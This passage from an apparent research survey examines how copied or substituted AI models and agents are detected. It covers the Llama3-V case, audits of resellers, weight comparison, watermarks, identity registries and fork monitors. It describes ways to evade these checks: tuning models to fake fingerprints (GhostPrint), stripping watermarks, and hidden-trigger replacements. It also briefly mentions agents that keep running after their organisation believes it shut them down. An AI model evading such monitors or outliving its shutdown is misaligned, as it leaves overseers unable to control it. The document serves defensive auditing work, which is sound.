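| MiniCPM right | 752 | 54 | 806 |
| MiniCPM wrong | 12 | 182 | 194 |
| Total | 764 | 236 | 1,000 |

If the two models' mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only about 46 images. Unrelated models that could read the script would both be wrong more often than that, because some images are harder than others. The identical wrong answers are better evidence of copying. The models agreed on about 870 images and were both right on 752, so they gave the same wrong answer on about 118.

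This is much stronger evidence than agreement between unrelated models on public multiple-choice tests, because there are many more ways to misread an ancient character than to choose a wrong option. The controls shared Llama 3 as an ancestor, so common descent from it can't explain the match. An owner could prepare for a similar test by training its model on harmless material that the owner never publishes.

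The South China Morning Post reported that two of Llama3-V's developers, both students at Stanford University, apologised and admitted that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's. Pandaily's *Stanford AI Project Authors Apologize for Plagiarizing Chinese Large Model* reports that they also promised to withdraw the model. This largely settled the dispute, although the quoted admission concerns the architecture and not the weights.

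### Pangu and Qwen

A dispute between two much larger companies remained unresolved. In July 2025 an anonymous author using the name HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The main evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of the two models' attention parameters, the weights that control how a model relates different parts of a text. Zhang (2025), writing for the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reported that HonestAGI also found a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code.

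The next day, Huawei's AI lab denied building Pangu by further training another company's model. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as claiming "key innovations in architecture design and technical features". Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also said it had followed the relevant standards when using other developers' open-source code.

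The second statement may well explain the copyright notice, since a company can reuse published code and still train its own weights. It doesn't explain the correlation of 0.927, but that figure suggests copying only if independently trained models score clearly lower. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. The claim is harder to assess because the accuser is anonymous and the analysis was deleted, but neither these facts nor Huawei's denial refutes it. The reports don't include a comparison of the two models' answers.

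### Audits of resellers

Resellers like those Anthropic blames for the distillation traffic are also suspected of selling access to an expensive model while secretly running a cheap one. Auditors can test this by comparing the reseller's answers with those of the official service, looking for differences instead of similarities.

*Real Money, Fake Models* found 17 unofficial resellers whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. The paper audited three of them, chosen for popularity, accessibility and range of models. On a medical exam benchmark, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly through the official service but about 37% through each reseller. Of 24 endpoints given fingerprint tests, 11 failed and 3 more lay unusually far from the official model.

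The drop in accuracy shows that customers weren't getting the official service's performance, but not what they were getting instead. Even when a fingerprint pointed to a specific other model, *Real Money, Fake Models* treats the match as evidence of substitution, not proof. The researchers didn't ask the resellers for an explanation, because the resellers might then have changed their endpoints. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four have since closed, so some of these cases will probably never be settled.

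An endpoint that passes an audit can still be unauthorised. The official providers' terms forbid customers from reselling access, so a reseller may be serving exactly the advertised model without permission.

Newer audits report better accuracy. *KBF* (2026) compared 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families, using questions at the edge of what a model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a reseller, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Sixteen comparisons are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if they were independent, the result would be compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 17%.

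False alarms are a realistic concern because a reseller can run the right model with a different system prompt or randomness settings. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that such changes can shift the answers enough to make it look as if the model has been swapped for another.

A reseller can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. If it sends a fifth of them, an audit of 50 requests will receive about ten answers from the substitute, and a test that looks only at which model most of the answers resemble will find nothing wrong. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method for estimating the share of requests sent to the substitute, provided the auditor already has the substitute's fingerprint. It also cites work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to pass fingerprint audits. Conversely, a thief might train a stolen model so that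 it no longer matches the original's fingerprint.

### Copies that nobody noticed

These cases can't provide an error rate for any detection method. Llama3-V attracted attention because its developers had left MiniCPM's code and tokenizer almost intact. A developer who replaced both might have escaped notice, and nobody knows how many have.

Public disputes can't be used to estimate what share of copies people detect, because nobody knows how many copies exist. If ten disputes became public and eight involved real copying, people would have found 80% of the copies if only ten existed, but 1% if there were 800. The false positive rate is just as uncertain, because it depends on how many innocent pairs of models somebody compared, and companies have little reason to announce that they checked a rival and found nothing. Accusations such as the one against Huawei don't count as correct or incorrect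 until somebody establishes where the model came from.

This problem affects audits of resellers less, because the auditors choose their targets before they see any results. But the three services in *Real Money, Fake Models* were not a random sample, and the researchers decline to generalise from them to the other 14. They also couldn't see which models the endpoints were running, so they don't know how many of the 11 failed fingerprint tests were false alarms.

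## How a flagged pair can be confirmed as a copy

If the insurance company finds its agent and the rival's suspiciously alike, it needs more direct evidence of copying. It could compare the models' weights or check the rival's agent for a secret mark it hid in its own before release. It needs separate records to find out whether a copy is permitted.

### Comparing weights

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compares two models in two stages. The first looks only at the configuration files, which describe each model's architecture. If these leave the matter open, the kit loads the weights and measures five kinds of similarity:

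- the geometric relationships between token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model
- the distribution of the embeddings' lengths, which reflects how often words occurred in training
- the values in the normalisation layers, small components that fine-tuning hardly changes
- the way the size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last
- the direct similarity of weights in corresponding layers, which should be close to zero for independently trained models

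The kit combines these into a score between 0 and 1, with a threshold of 0.70 for related models. It ignores tokenizer similarity because independently trained models, such as StableLM and Pythia, can share a tokenizer.

An investigator should probably insist on the second stage. Cisco says identical architecture specifications are enough to classify two models as related, but it also says a configuration file can't show whether anyone copied the weights. However, the kit correctly classified Open LLaMA and Llama-2 as unrelated despite their shared architecture, so the first stage may be stricter than the description suggests.

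All four of the kit's errors on its benchmark seem to be related pairs that it missed. If so, its recall was about 93% on the 55 related pairs, and it had no false positives on the 56 unrelated ones. With so few unrelated pairs, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 5%. The kit is accurate enough to check one suspect, but not to search millions of pairs.

Cisco also chose the test pairs for its own tool. Weight comparison in general has some outside support, because another weight-based method, HuRef-ICS, did well in the SELF paper's tests.

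The harder problem for the insurance company is getting the weights, which the rival or a court would have to hand over. The rival could also hand over a different model from the one it runs. The insurance company could check for this by running the weights itself with the rival's prompt and harness, then applying the two-sample test by Gao and colleagues.

A match shows shared lineage but not who copied whom, and two companies that fine-tuned the same open model should also get one.

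### The Nemotron test

Some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models have base weights from Qwen, while others, according to NVIDIA's documentation, use weights from Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's own. Cisco and VAIL, which fingerprints models by their behaviour, could therefore use the family to test their tools. They checked how often Qwen models appeared among the nearest neighbours of the Qwen-based Nemotrons.

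| | Cisco's kit (weights) | VAIL's method (behaviour) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models in the catalogue | 184 | 1,159 |
| Qwen's share of the catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen's share of the nearest neighbours | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Ratio of the two shares | 1.74 | 1.89 |

Both methods found more Qwen neighbours than expected from Qwen's share of the catalogues. Google and Meta models, which have no documented Qwen weights, showed no consistent excess of Qwen neighbours. The result is therefore unlikely to come only from the large number of Qwen models in the catalogues.

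Cisco also reports that the Qwen-based group had the most Qwen neighbours under both methods, followed by the NVIDIA-based and then the Llama-based group. This adds only limited further evidence, because NVIDIA's documentation can be used to predict only which group should come first, and with three groups the right one would come first a third of the time by chance.

The test shows that traces of an upstream model can survive further training and a new name, but not that either method can confirm a particular pair. In VAIL's results, 72% of the nearest neighbours of Qwen-based models were not Qwen models. This means that one Qwen neighbour is weak evidence of Qwen ancestry. It roughly doubles the odds, whereas a flag from the detector in the earlier base-rate example multiplied them by 900. The 72% is not a miss rate, because a list of neighbours will include other relatives.

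The companies were also testing their own tools on a case where they knew what answer to expect. Cisco itself says a fingerprint match is a reason to investigate further, not proof of lineage.

### Marks in copied harnesses

The order in which both insurance agents ask for documents would be much better evidence of copying if the company had used a secret key to choose it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of mark on copied harnesses in *What Survives Self-Evolution*.

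The agent plays ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks in which it often has to find an object. Its harness contains a table of likely places for 61 types of object, estimated from 3,493 public games. For an apple, the fridge, the dining table and the side table are about equally promising, so the order in which the agent tries them hardly matters. The owner's secret key determines the order when places are this close. With one key, the agent tries the side table first, then the fridge, then the dining table.

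A tester can read the mark from the agent's actions without seeing its code. The tester has the agent play at least 40 games and counts the searches that follow the order set by the owner's key. The tester then repeats the count for 199 other keys to see how many matches to expect by chance. The test detects a copy if at most one of those keys gets at least as many matches as the owner's, which gives a p-value of 0.01 or less.

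Li and colleagues assumed that a plagiarist would try to improve a leaked harness automatically. The programs they used for this have a language model rewrite the code repeatedly and keep the versions that score better. The plagiarist does not know about the mark, but the model can still destroy it by accident when rewriting the code. The next table covers copies in which the program kept at least one rewrite of the file that held the mark.

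| Improvement program | Model that rewrote the code | Copies detected |
|---|---|---:|
| GEPA | Qwen3.6 | 34 of 35 |
| GEPA | Llama-3.3-70B | 7 of 7 |
| GEPA | gpt-6-luna | 6 of 8 |
| GEPA | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 6 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Qwen3.6 | 15 of 20 |
| Total | | 62 of 76 |

The result depended mostly on how each model edited code. Llama copied the file almost word for word. gpt-6-luna deleted many rows but usually kept the remaining ones in order. gpt-oss-120b replaced most of the table with a comment saying the table was unchanged, and GEPA saved that shortened file as the new version, which removed the mark.

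The table also raises the agent's success rate from 83.6% to 88.2%, so a plagiarist has a reason to keep it. However, this gives the mark only limited protection. The researchers calculate that a program that judges each rewrite on three games accepts one that drops the table 87% as often as one that doesn't affect performance. With ten games, it does so 73% as often.

Detection of the mark fell from 34 of 36 copies after one accepted rewrite to 28 of 40 after two or more. Few copies had gone through many rewrites, so the mark's long-term survival is uncertain. The mark still did much better than a text watermark in the prompt, which survived in none of 12 copies that GEPA had rewritten.

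Li and colleagues also compared the agents' behaviour without using the key. This comparison found 78 of 127 altered copies at a threshold that flagged none of the harnesses built separately from the same data. With the key, they found 112 of the 127.

### False claims with a random key

Someone with a randomly chosen key would pass the 199-key test 0.77% of the time at 134 games. If the insurance company checked its key against 9,999 other instances, it would get about 77 false matches.

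Testing against more keys allows a stricter threshold. Li and colleagues applied several rules to all 132 experimental copies whose marked file had changed, and to harnesses that somebody could have built independently from the same public games.

| Keys for comparison | Highest p-value accepted | Copies detected | Flags in 6,268 tests of independent harnesses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 199 | 0.01 | 114 of 132 | 35 |
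| 100,000 | 0.01 | 114 of 132 | 47 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 114 of 132 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 114 of 132 | 0 |

At the strictest threshold, a random key should produce only about one false match among 9,999 instances. The 6,268 tests involve 76 owners' keys and reuse the same harnesses, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests. But the stricter rule lost none of the copies, which is a much better tradeoff between false matches and missed copies than similarity scores usually offer.

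The owner must also be able to prove that it chose the key before release. When a random key passed the 199-key test, a median of 437 of the 100,000 other keys did at least as well. A dishonest claimant could therefore watch an agent first and then pick one of hundreds of matching keys. Depositing an encrypted copy of the key with a third party would prevent this.

Anyone who knows how the mark works can remove it by shuffling the near-ties, without measurably harming the agent. A plagiarist may also remove it by accident. When the researchers asked Qwen3.6 for more general code or for code without built-in data, it dropped the table in 75–100% of rewrites.

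All the successful tests come from one game. A second experiment marked the order in which a telephone-support agent suggests checks, and GEPA changed that list in all 38 accepted rewrites. The insurance company would need a table that improves its agent's work, contains near-ties and determines an order that customers can see. Even then, a paying licensee's copy would carry the same mark as a stolen one. Giving each licensee its own key might distinguish the two, but the study didn't test this.

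### Watermarks that pass to imitation models

A rival that trains its own model on the agent's answers never receives the harness or the mark in it. *On Protecting Agentic Systems’ Intellectual Property via Watermarking* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes AgentWM, a watermark in the record of actions that customers see. Of the 29 platforms the paper surveyed, 24 hide an agent's reasoning but list the tools it used.

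AgentWM uses actions that have the same effect. An agent can send an email through Outlook or Gmail, and it can move a file in one step or copy it and delete the original. If the agent would normally choose option $w$ with probability $p$, AgentWM raises that probability to

$$\hat p=\frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{p\,e^{\delta}+1-p}$$

where $\delta$ sets the strength of the watermark. At $\delta=2$, an option that the agent chose half the time appears 88% of the time. A model trained on these records should learn the same preference.

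Each customer receives a different combination of 5 to 20 such preferences, which could help the owner identify the account that supplied the training data. To test a suspect, the owner gives it a private set of tasks and compares its choices with each watermarked distribution. Wang and colleagues recommend judging the suspect an imitation if at least three preferences match closely.

Researchers trained 36 models on watermarked records and 36 on clean records from the same dataset. The clean models are good controls because they learned the same task. The F1 score was close to 1 with suitable thresholds, but the researchers chose those thresholds after seeing results on these models. Even if none of the 36 clean models had triggered a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be up to 8%.

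Tracing the account was harder. Among 12 guilty customers and 50,000 innocent ones, the method ranked the right customer first in 81–94% of cases, depending on the type of task. The account might also belong to a reseller, as many did in the campaigns Anthropic reported, so a correct match wouldn't necessarily identify who trained the model.

The claim that attackers can't remove the watermark needs more evidence. An attacker who knew the general method identified marked actions with an F1 of only 0.235, and the attempted removal lowered the responses' quality score from 0.612 to 0.391. But the published removal tests don't show whether a model trained on the altered records would still carry the watermark. The tests in which the imitator started from a different base model measure its performance, but not whether the owner could detect it.

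AgentWM also appears to change the record after the agent has acted. A customer's log might then show Gmail when the agent used Outlook. An insurance company that has to document how it handled a claim might therefore be unable to use the method.

*How To Catch a Distilled Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a signature in the model's token probabilities. Further training teaches the model to make 256 randomly chosen tokens slightly more or less likely whenever a particular internal unit is active, with a different pattern for each unit. The tester looks for these patterns in the suspect's token probabilities and compares the match with those for 1,000 random keys.

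The experiment used one pair of Qwen2.5 models, a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a student with 1.5 billion. The test detected the signature when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities. When the student learned only from the tokens the teacher chose, which is closer to what a rival could do with an ordinary account, the p-value was 0.012, or 0.035 after a correction for patterns already present in the original teacher. Both figures would pass the usual 5% threshold, but neither met the experiment's stricter one. The result is preliminary until somebody repeats the experiment with more models, including unmarked students of other teachers. The tester also needs token probabilities, which the insurance company can't get from its rival's web page.

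### Copying memory does not copy authority

Neither weights nor marks show whether a copy is permitted. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, discuss this problem for agents with long-term memory. If someone copies such an agent's files to a second server, both instances have the same name and memories and can give the same answers about who they are. Zhao and Zhao argue that only the instance its custodians have authorised may continue as the original agent.

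The software Enoch tracks which instance of an agent is current with a number that increases when the agent moves to a new host. Before the move, the old instance stops work and Enoch blocks it from restarting. The new instance receives the higher number, and Enoch rejects any action that carries an old one. In supervised tests, none of the 14 instances that had handed over their work could be restarted.

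One agent moved between two computers, switched from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and then moved from Slack to Telegram, keeping its identity record and memory throughout. An authorised successor can therefore run on another model and behave differently from its predecessor. An unauthorised copy may behave exactly the same as the original, so comparing behaviour could misclassify both.

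The scheme relies on the custodians' decisions and on software that follows the numbers, rather than on cryptographic signatures. Zhao and Zhao explicitly exclude malicious copies with working passwords or access tokens from the scheme's scope. The services that such a copy uses would have to reject it or cancel its credentials. For example, if the insurance agent pays claims through a bank, the bank would need to know which instance is current.

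### Registered identities and changed weights

A digital signature lets an outsider check a record without trusting whoever presents it. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each agent a key pair and recording its public key on a blockchain. The record also contains a hash of the agent's weights, which is a short code computed from the weights file. If the file changes, so does the hash. A responsible person can sign a credential that allows the agent to do certain things for a limited time.

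A thief without the private key can't impersonate the registered agent, but can register a stolen copy under a new key, with the same hash and a different responsible person. The signatures would be valid, but they would show only who is responsible for that copy. Showing that the copy was permitted would require a licence credential signed by the model's owner.

The hash doesn't prove which model is running either. The agent's operator keeps the weights private, so an outsider can't recompute the hash and compare it with the registered one. Ramil and colleagues propose monitoring the agent's behaviour instead, including its response time and how often it refuses requests. Under their theorem on tampering, the monitor will detect replaced weights if the replacement moves at least one monitored measure beyond its tolerance.

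The theorem's guarantee depends almost entirely on the second condition, that new weights will move some measure far enough to be detected. The theorem doesn't prove this, and Ramil and colleagues call it an empirical assumption and leave open how widely it holds. Suppose an agent refuses 3% of requests, and the monitor raises an alarm when the rate over 1,000 requests is more than three standard errors from normal. The alarm limits are about 1.4% and 4.6%, so a replacement that refuses 4% would usually go unnoticed. With 10,000 requests, the upper limit would be about 3.5%, and the monitor would usually detect the replacement.

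Earlier experiments support the assumption only in part. The test by Gao and colleagues often detected even light fine-tuning from a model's text, but it missed many quantised or watermarked versions. Refusal rates and response times are much cruder measures than the text. A replacement that misbehaves only after a secret trigger would also pass if the trigger never came up during monitoring.

Behaviour can also change when the weights do not. In the researchers' example, an agent that should respond within 200 milliseconds takes 220, and they acknowledge that a busy server could be the cause. Adding measures makes a replacement harder to hide but increases false alarms. If a monitor tracked eight independent measures with limits of three standard errors, about 2% of unchanged agents would trigger an alarm in each period, or more than 200 in a population of 10,000.

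Even an accurate hash can't establish lineage. A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but models with different hashes may still be related. For example, converting the weights to another file format changes the hash, but the result is still the same model under Cisco's definition.

### Missing signatures

In the formal model by Ramil and colleagues, a missing entry can mean that the attribute doesn't apply to an agent or that the agent has withheld it. A missing licence credential is ambiguous in the same way. The operator may have bought the agent before the register existed, may have an ordinary paper contract, or may prefer not to publish its suppliers. A missing credential therefore shows only that the operator has not proved it has permission.

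A missing credential is stronger evidence of theft when more licensees have one. Suppose the company has confirmed 105 copies of its agent, of which 100 are licensed and 5 are stolen. If 80 of the licensed copies have a signed credential, 25 copies lack one, and only a fifth of those are stolen. If 99 of the licensed copies have one, 6 copies lack it, and 5 of those are stolen. In both cases, the company would have to check its contracts before accusing anyone.

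## What reliable monitoring would require

An owner who waits for a suspect will miss any fork that nobody happens to notice. Finding such forks means comparing many instances and then clearing the innocent ones. Researchers have tested most of the parts of such a monitor separately. Together they suggest this procedure:

1. Register the authorised instances.
2. Send every instance the same probes.
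3. Set thresholds using authorised pairs that run the same model as well as pairs of unrelated models.
4. Screen the pairs with a cheap similarity score.
5. Retest the flagged pairs with fresh probes.
6. Look for other evidence of copying.
7. Have a person review each case, and let the operator reply before anyone acts on it.

### What the register should hold

The register of licensed instances comes first because, as *Detecting Shadow AI* argues, behaviour can't show whether an instance is authorised. Once the monitor knows that an owner has licensed 2,000 instances of one model, it can exclude pairs of those instances before anyone spends time investigating them.

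A fork register would need to hold more than a list of names. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes judging an agent's interactions against an explicit record of who is acting, on whose behalf, with which tools and data, for how long and, where relevant, for what purpose. The register could use the same fields. If the insurance company had licensed its agent to a broker for household claims until December, the register would show that the broker may not use it for car claims or keep it running in January. A working password is weak evidence that a use is permitted, since an authorised system can end up acting for the wrong person.

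The register should also record innocent reasons for similarity, such as a common supplier. If 95 of 10,000 instances come from one supplier, they form 4,465 pairs, and a single entry could explain the similarity in every pair. Firms may not want to publish who supplies them, so the register's operator would have to keep such entries confidential and use them only to clear flags.

Permissions also end, and Reid and colleagues point out that in a decentralised system nobody can reliably tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Current systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which doesn't suit agents that run for months. A fork monitor could avoid part of this problem by checking the register each time it compares instances.

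### Choosing shared probes

Shared probes remove the need for a separate set for every reference model. *SetPrint* (2026), for example, compares two models by how each responds to the same altered questions, and it requires no training.

It is hard to find questions that suit every instance, because general ones reveal little and specialised agents may refuse them. In a small additional experiment, Chen and colleagues designed five questions for each of four professional tasks, such as contract analysis and clinical diagnosis. The AUC for copied prompts was 0.96 on the same model and 0.92 across models, well above the averages in their main test. These figures are uncertain because there were so few questions, but they also report that accuracy fell when they took the baseline from the wrong field. A monitor should therefore probably use one set of questions for every instance and an extra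 set for each profession.

Probes must not set off real actions. If a tester reports hail damage to an AI insurance agent, the agent may open a claim. A test mode would prevent this but would also reveal the probe to the operator, so asking which documents a claim would need is safer. Filters for suspicious input may also block odd-looking probes before they reach the model. When Hu and colleagues tried LLMPrint's prompts against two such filters, 95.0% got past one and 80.7% got past the other.

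### Setting thresholds on two kinds of pairs

Reliable monitoring would require a threshold based on both authorised pairs that run the same model, which show how much the behaviour of genuine copies can differ, and unrelated pairs, which show how similar the behaviour of separate agents can be. A threshold based only on unrelated pairs might miss most forks, and one based only on copies might flag half the population.

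Suppose authorised copies have an average similarity of 0.90, unrelated agents average 0.78, and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03. For 10,000 instances, two possible thresholds would give these results:

| Threshold | Copies found | False positive rate | False flags if nearly all pairs are unrelated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.87 | 84% | 0.13% | about 67,000 |
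| 0.92 | 25% | 0.00015% | about 76 |

Neither threshold would be satisfactory on its own, so a second test is needed. The figures for 0.92 also depend on the tail of the distribution, where real scores may not follow a normal curve. Recall is probably overestimated too, because authorised copies are often unmodified, while forks may have been modified.

The unrelated agents should include some that other teams built independently for the same job. The monitor should set its thresholds on data not used to develop the method. Wang and colleagues did this for LIDAR, their test of coding agents. They used nine groups of samples per model to develop the detector for unfamiliar models and six other groups to set its threshold, then froze both before the final test. LIDAR can also return "unknown", and a fork monitor needs the same option for instances that refuse most of its probes.

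### From a flag to an accusation

Among 50 million pairs, many that score above 0.87 will do so partly by chance. Analysing the same answers again would include the same coincidences, so the second test needs answers to new questions.

Suppose 60,000 of the 67,000 false flags are due to chance and 7,000 to real resemblance. If the fresh test has the same false positive rate for the chance matches, it will flag only about 80 of them again. It will flag nearly all of the other 7,000 again, because those agents really are alike. To clear these pairs, the monitor has to find out why they are alike, from the register or from evidence such as weights and hidden marks.

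The findings should stay separate in the case file. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* recommends treating a classifier's output as limited evidence and warns against merging linked findings into a conclusion they don't support. A file might record that two agents scored higher than 99.9% of the control pairs, that the register contains no licence, and that nobody has checked the weights. Combining these into a "theft score" of 95% would hide the fact that the weights are unchecked.

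A single investigator who spent one working day on each flagged pair would need more than 30 years to review 7,000 of them. Investigators should therefore group the pairs before reviewing them. If 4,465 of the pairs come from the supplier with 95 customers, one enquiry may cover them all, provided every agent in the group resembles all the others.

The reviewer should then save the agent's answers, in case the operator changes the agent once contacted. After that, the reviewer should describe the evidence to the operator and ask for an explanation. The operator may have a contract that was never entered in the register, or may be able to name a common supplier. A reply can also strengthen the case, as the developers' explanation of their tokenizer did in the Llama3-V dispute.

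A right of reply matters most to small firms, which can lose customers over a false accusation and may lack the training records to disprove it. Chen and colleagues describe their results as statistical evidence rather than legal conclusions, and note that the legal status of copying a prompt varies between jurisdictions.

### The cost of querying

With 25 probes and three answers to each, monitoring 10,000 instances takes 750,000 queries. Doubling the population doubles the queries to 1.5 million, while the number of pairs rises from 50 million to 200 million. The embeddings that Chen and colleagues used have 384 numbers, so each instance would have a fingerprint of 9,600 numbers. Comparing all 50 million pairs would take about 480 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes.

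If each answer has at most 400 tokens, the limit in that study, one round produces at most 300 million tokens, which would cost no more than $3,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. But 25 probes may be too few, because the calculation behind that number ignores false positives. Hu and colleagues needed about 300 prompts for stable results, although with a different method.

| Test | Work per instance | Total for 10,000 instances |
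|---|---:|---:|
| 25 probes, three answers each | 75 queries | 750,000 queries |
| 300 probes, three answers each | 900 queries | 9 million queries |
| One LIDAR sample | 6 coding tasks | 60,000 tasks |
| 15 LIDAR samples | 90 coding tasks | 900,000 tasks |

A coding task takes many model calls, so tests like LIDAR should be saved for the second stage and used only on coding agents. Monthly runs of the test that needs the fewest queries would take 9 million queries a year.

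The first screen saves money only if it clears most instances, and it can clear most pairs without doing that. With 67,000 false flags, the average instance appears in about 13 flagged pairs, so almost the whole population will need the second test unless the flags are concentrated on a few instances. With 76 false flags, at most 152 innocent instances would need the second test, but the screen would miss three quarters of the forks.

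### Who could run the monitor

Getting access to the instances is a bigger obstacle than paying for the queries. The three most plausible operators would each see a different part of the population.

| Operator | What it could see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests and account details for models it hosts | Copies on other companies' servers |
| Platform that hosts agents | Agents on the platform, possibly including their actions | Agents elsewhere |
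| Trusted third party | Registered references and any instance it may question | Instances that are hidden or refuse its probes |

A provider has the best records but would be investigating its own competitors and customers. A platform could make regular probing a condition of access. Reid and colleagues note that a platform operator can monitor how agents interact because it sits between them, but nobody has this position by default on the open internet. They also find no widely trusted issuer of agent identities. Their closest comparison is Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites and became almost universal. They suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to set up an equivalent for agents, but none has taken this on.

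*RAI2* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early scheme for third-party audits, modelled on copyright registration for software. The owner timestamps a record of its model's outputs and the other data needed for a comparison, then seals it cryptographically. The third party can't read the sealed record, and the owner can't change it. In a dispute, the owner opens the record and the third party queries the suspect model, with a target of about 1,000 queries. If both sides have registered, the earlier registrant counts as the owner.

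To compare models, RAI2 sends random inputs to the owner's model and trains a small network to compress and rebuild its outputs. This network should also rebuild a close relative's outputs with little error. If $e$ is its error on the suspect's outputs and $b$ is the lowest error expected for an independent model, the similarity is

$$s=\frac{\max(b-e,0)}{b}$$

With $b=0.10$ and $e=0.02$, the similarity is 0.8. Dong and colleagues report 99.75% accuracy in classifying fine-tuned models, but they tested the scheme on image classifiers and small text models. The scheme also requires the suspect model's confidence scores, which a chat agent normally doesn't provide.

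RAI2's security proof assumes that independently trained models have a similarity of zero. Language models break this assumption, because unrelated ones often give similar answers. The rule favouring the earlier registrant also helps a thief who registers a stolen model before its owner does. The sealed record is still useful, because it stops an owner from adjusting a reference after seeing a rival's product.

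A third party would also have to limit who sees the results. A full list of similar pairs could reveal which firms share a supplier, even if none of them had done anything wrong. An owner needs to see only the flags that involve its own registered agents and have passed the second test. An accused operator also needs to see the evidence in its own case. Using probes instead of customer logs would keep private conversations out of the comparison.

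### Models tuned to match a fingerprint

A match is less trustworthy if someone can fake it. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, showed that a dishonest service could tune a small model to pass as a larger one. They tested their method, GhostPrint, on three pairs of models against detection methods including LLMmap and the two-sample test by Gao and colleagues. The table shows how often the smaller model passed as the larger one.

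| Smaller and larger model | LLMmap, before tuning | LLMmap, after | Two-sample test, before | Two-sample test, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma, 2B and 7B | 12% | 95% | 7% | 23% |
| Qwen2, 1.5B and 7B | 4% | 76% | 33% | 40% |
| Phi-3, 3.8B and 14B | 6% | 80% | 43% | 60% |

The imitations did almost as well on LLMmap as the genuine larger models, which passed 81–92% of the time. The two-sample test was much harder to fool, although it often accepted the smaller Qwen2 and Phi-3 models even before tuning. Its results are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each came from only 30 trials. If so, Qwen2's rise from 33% to 40% would be two extra passes.

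Imitating a model from another family was mostly harder. The tuned models passed LLMmap in 0% and 6% of trials and the two-sample test in 33% and 7%, but they passed a third test, which only had to tell two models apart, more than 95% of the time. The experiments did not include leading commercial models.

Fresh probes offer only partial protection, because GhostPrint worked on questions held back from the tuning. The imitator had to know the kind of question and the scoring method. Zhang, Li and Wang prove, for a simplified part of a network, that a small adjustment can't match a larger model on every input but can come close on a narrow range of inputs. This is a good reason to vary the type of probe in the second test and to include tests of ability. After tuning, the small Gemma model still scored 38% on MMLU, compared with 59% for the model it imitated.

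GhostPrint trains the imitation on the larger model's answers, so a match might correctly point to distillation, but it would not be evidence that somebody had stolen the weights. A dishonest claimant could also tune its own model to resemble a rival's and then accuse the rival of copying. A sealed reference that is older than the rival's model would make this much harder. Thieves can also tune a stolen model away from its fingerprint, so the lack of a match doesn't clear a suspect.

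### Whether to search without a suspect

Chen and colleagues call their method a "verification tool, not a discovery tool" and recommend using it only where there is reasonable prior suspicion, not for speculative surveillance. This restriction limits how many people have to answer an accusation and avoids the very low base rates of a search through all pairs.

The argument for searching without a suspect is that suspicion depends on luck. Llama3-V became a suspect because a user looked at its code. A thief who copies only the weights and offers a different product may never attract attention. Reid and colleagues also describe agents that keep running after their organisation believes it has shut them down, which nobody would suspect because nobody knows they are still running.

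The harm caused by a false flag depends on the response to it. Reid and colleagues suggest using behaviour and account data to look for groups of fake identities, much as online marketplaces look for fake reviews. If a platform gives a suspicious group's votes less weight until it has checked them, a mistake is fairly easy to correct, whereas a public accusation of theft against a company is much harder to undo.

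Owners can also find forks of their registered agents without suspecting a particular instance or comparing every pair. If 500 owners each register one agent and compare it with the other 9,999 instances, they make about 5 million comparisons, a tenth of the total. Comparing the remaining pairs would reveal only forks of unregistered agents, which may have no owner to say whether the fork is authorised.

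Searching from registered references therefore seems the better default, though it still goes beyond what Chen and colleagues recommend. Comparing all pairs makes more sense on a platform that needs to find coordinated groups and can check who runs each agent.

### The missing validation study

None of the tests discussed so far shows how the full procedure would perform. To find out, researchers would need to test it on a population in which they know the origin of every instance, and then on real deployments.

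The known population should include at least 200 forks, made by fine-tuning, distillation, merging, and copying prompts or harnesses onto other models. A separate team should make some of them and try to disguise them, and the people who run the monitor shouldn't know which instances are forks. If they found 180 of the 200, recall would be 90%, give or take about 4 percentage points. The study should also report recall for each kind of fork, because overall recall could be high even if the monitor missed every distilled fork.

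Authorised duplicates should run with different prompts, tools and harnesses, to test whether the monitor recognises them as related and whether the register then clears them. The innocent instances should include agents that separate teams built from the same brief. For the insurance company, that would mean dozens of claims agents whose developers never saw one another's work.

The study should hold out whole model families when choosing probes and setting thresholds, not just single models as in LIDAR's test. To measure how quickly a fingerprint goes out of date, it should also freeze its references and repeat the test after one month and after six, while operators update their agents and developers release new models.

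The false positive rate is the hardest thing to measure. If the researchers used only pairs that don't share an instance, they would need about 3.3 million unrelated instances to show a rate below the 1 in 555,000 of the earlier example. They would have to use overlapping pairs as well and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole lineages. Wang and colleagues similarly resampled whole models and got a range of 86% to 96% for LIDAR's accuracy in OpenCode.

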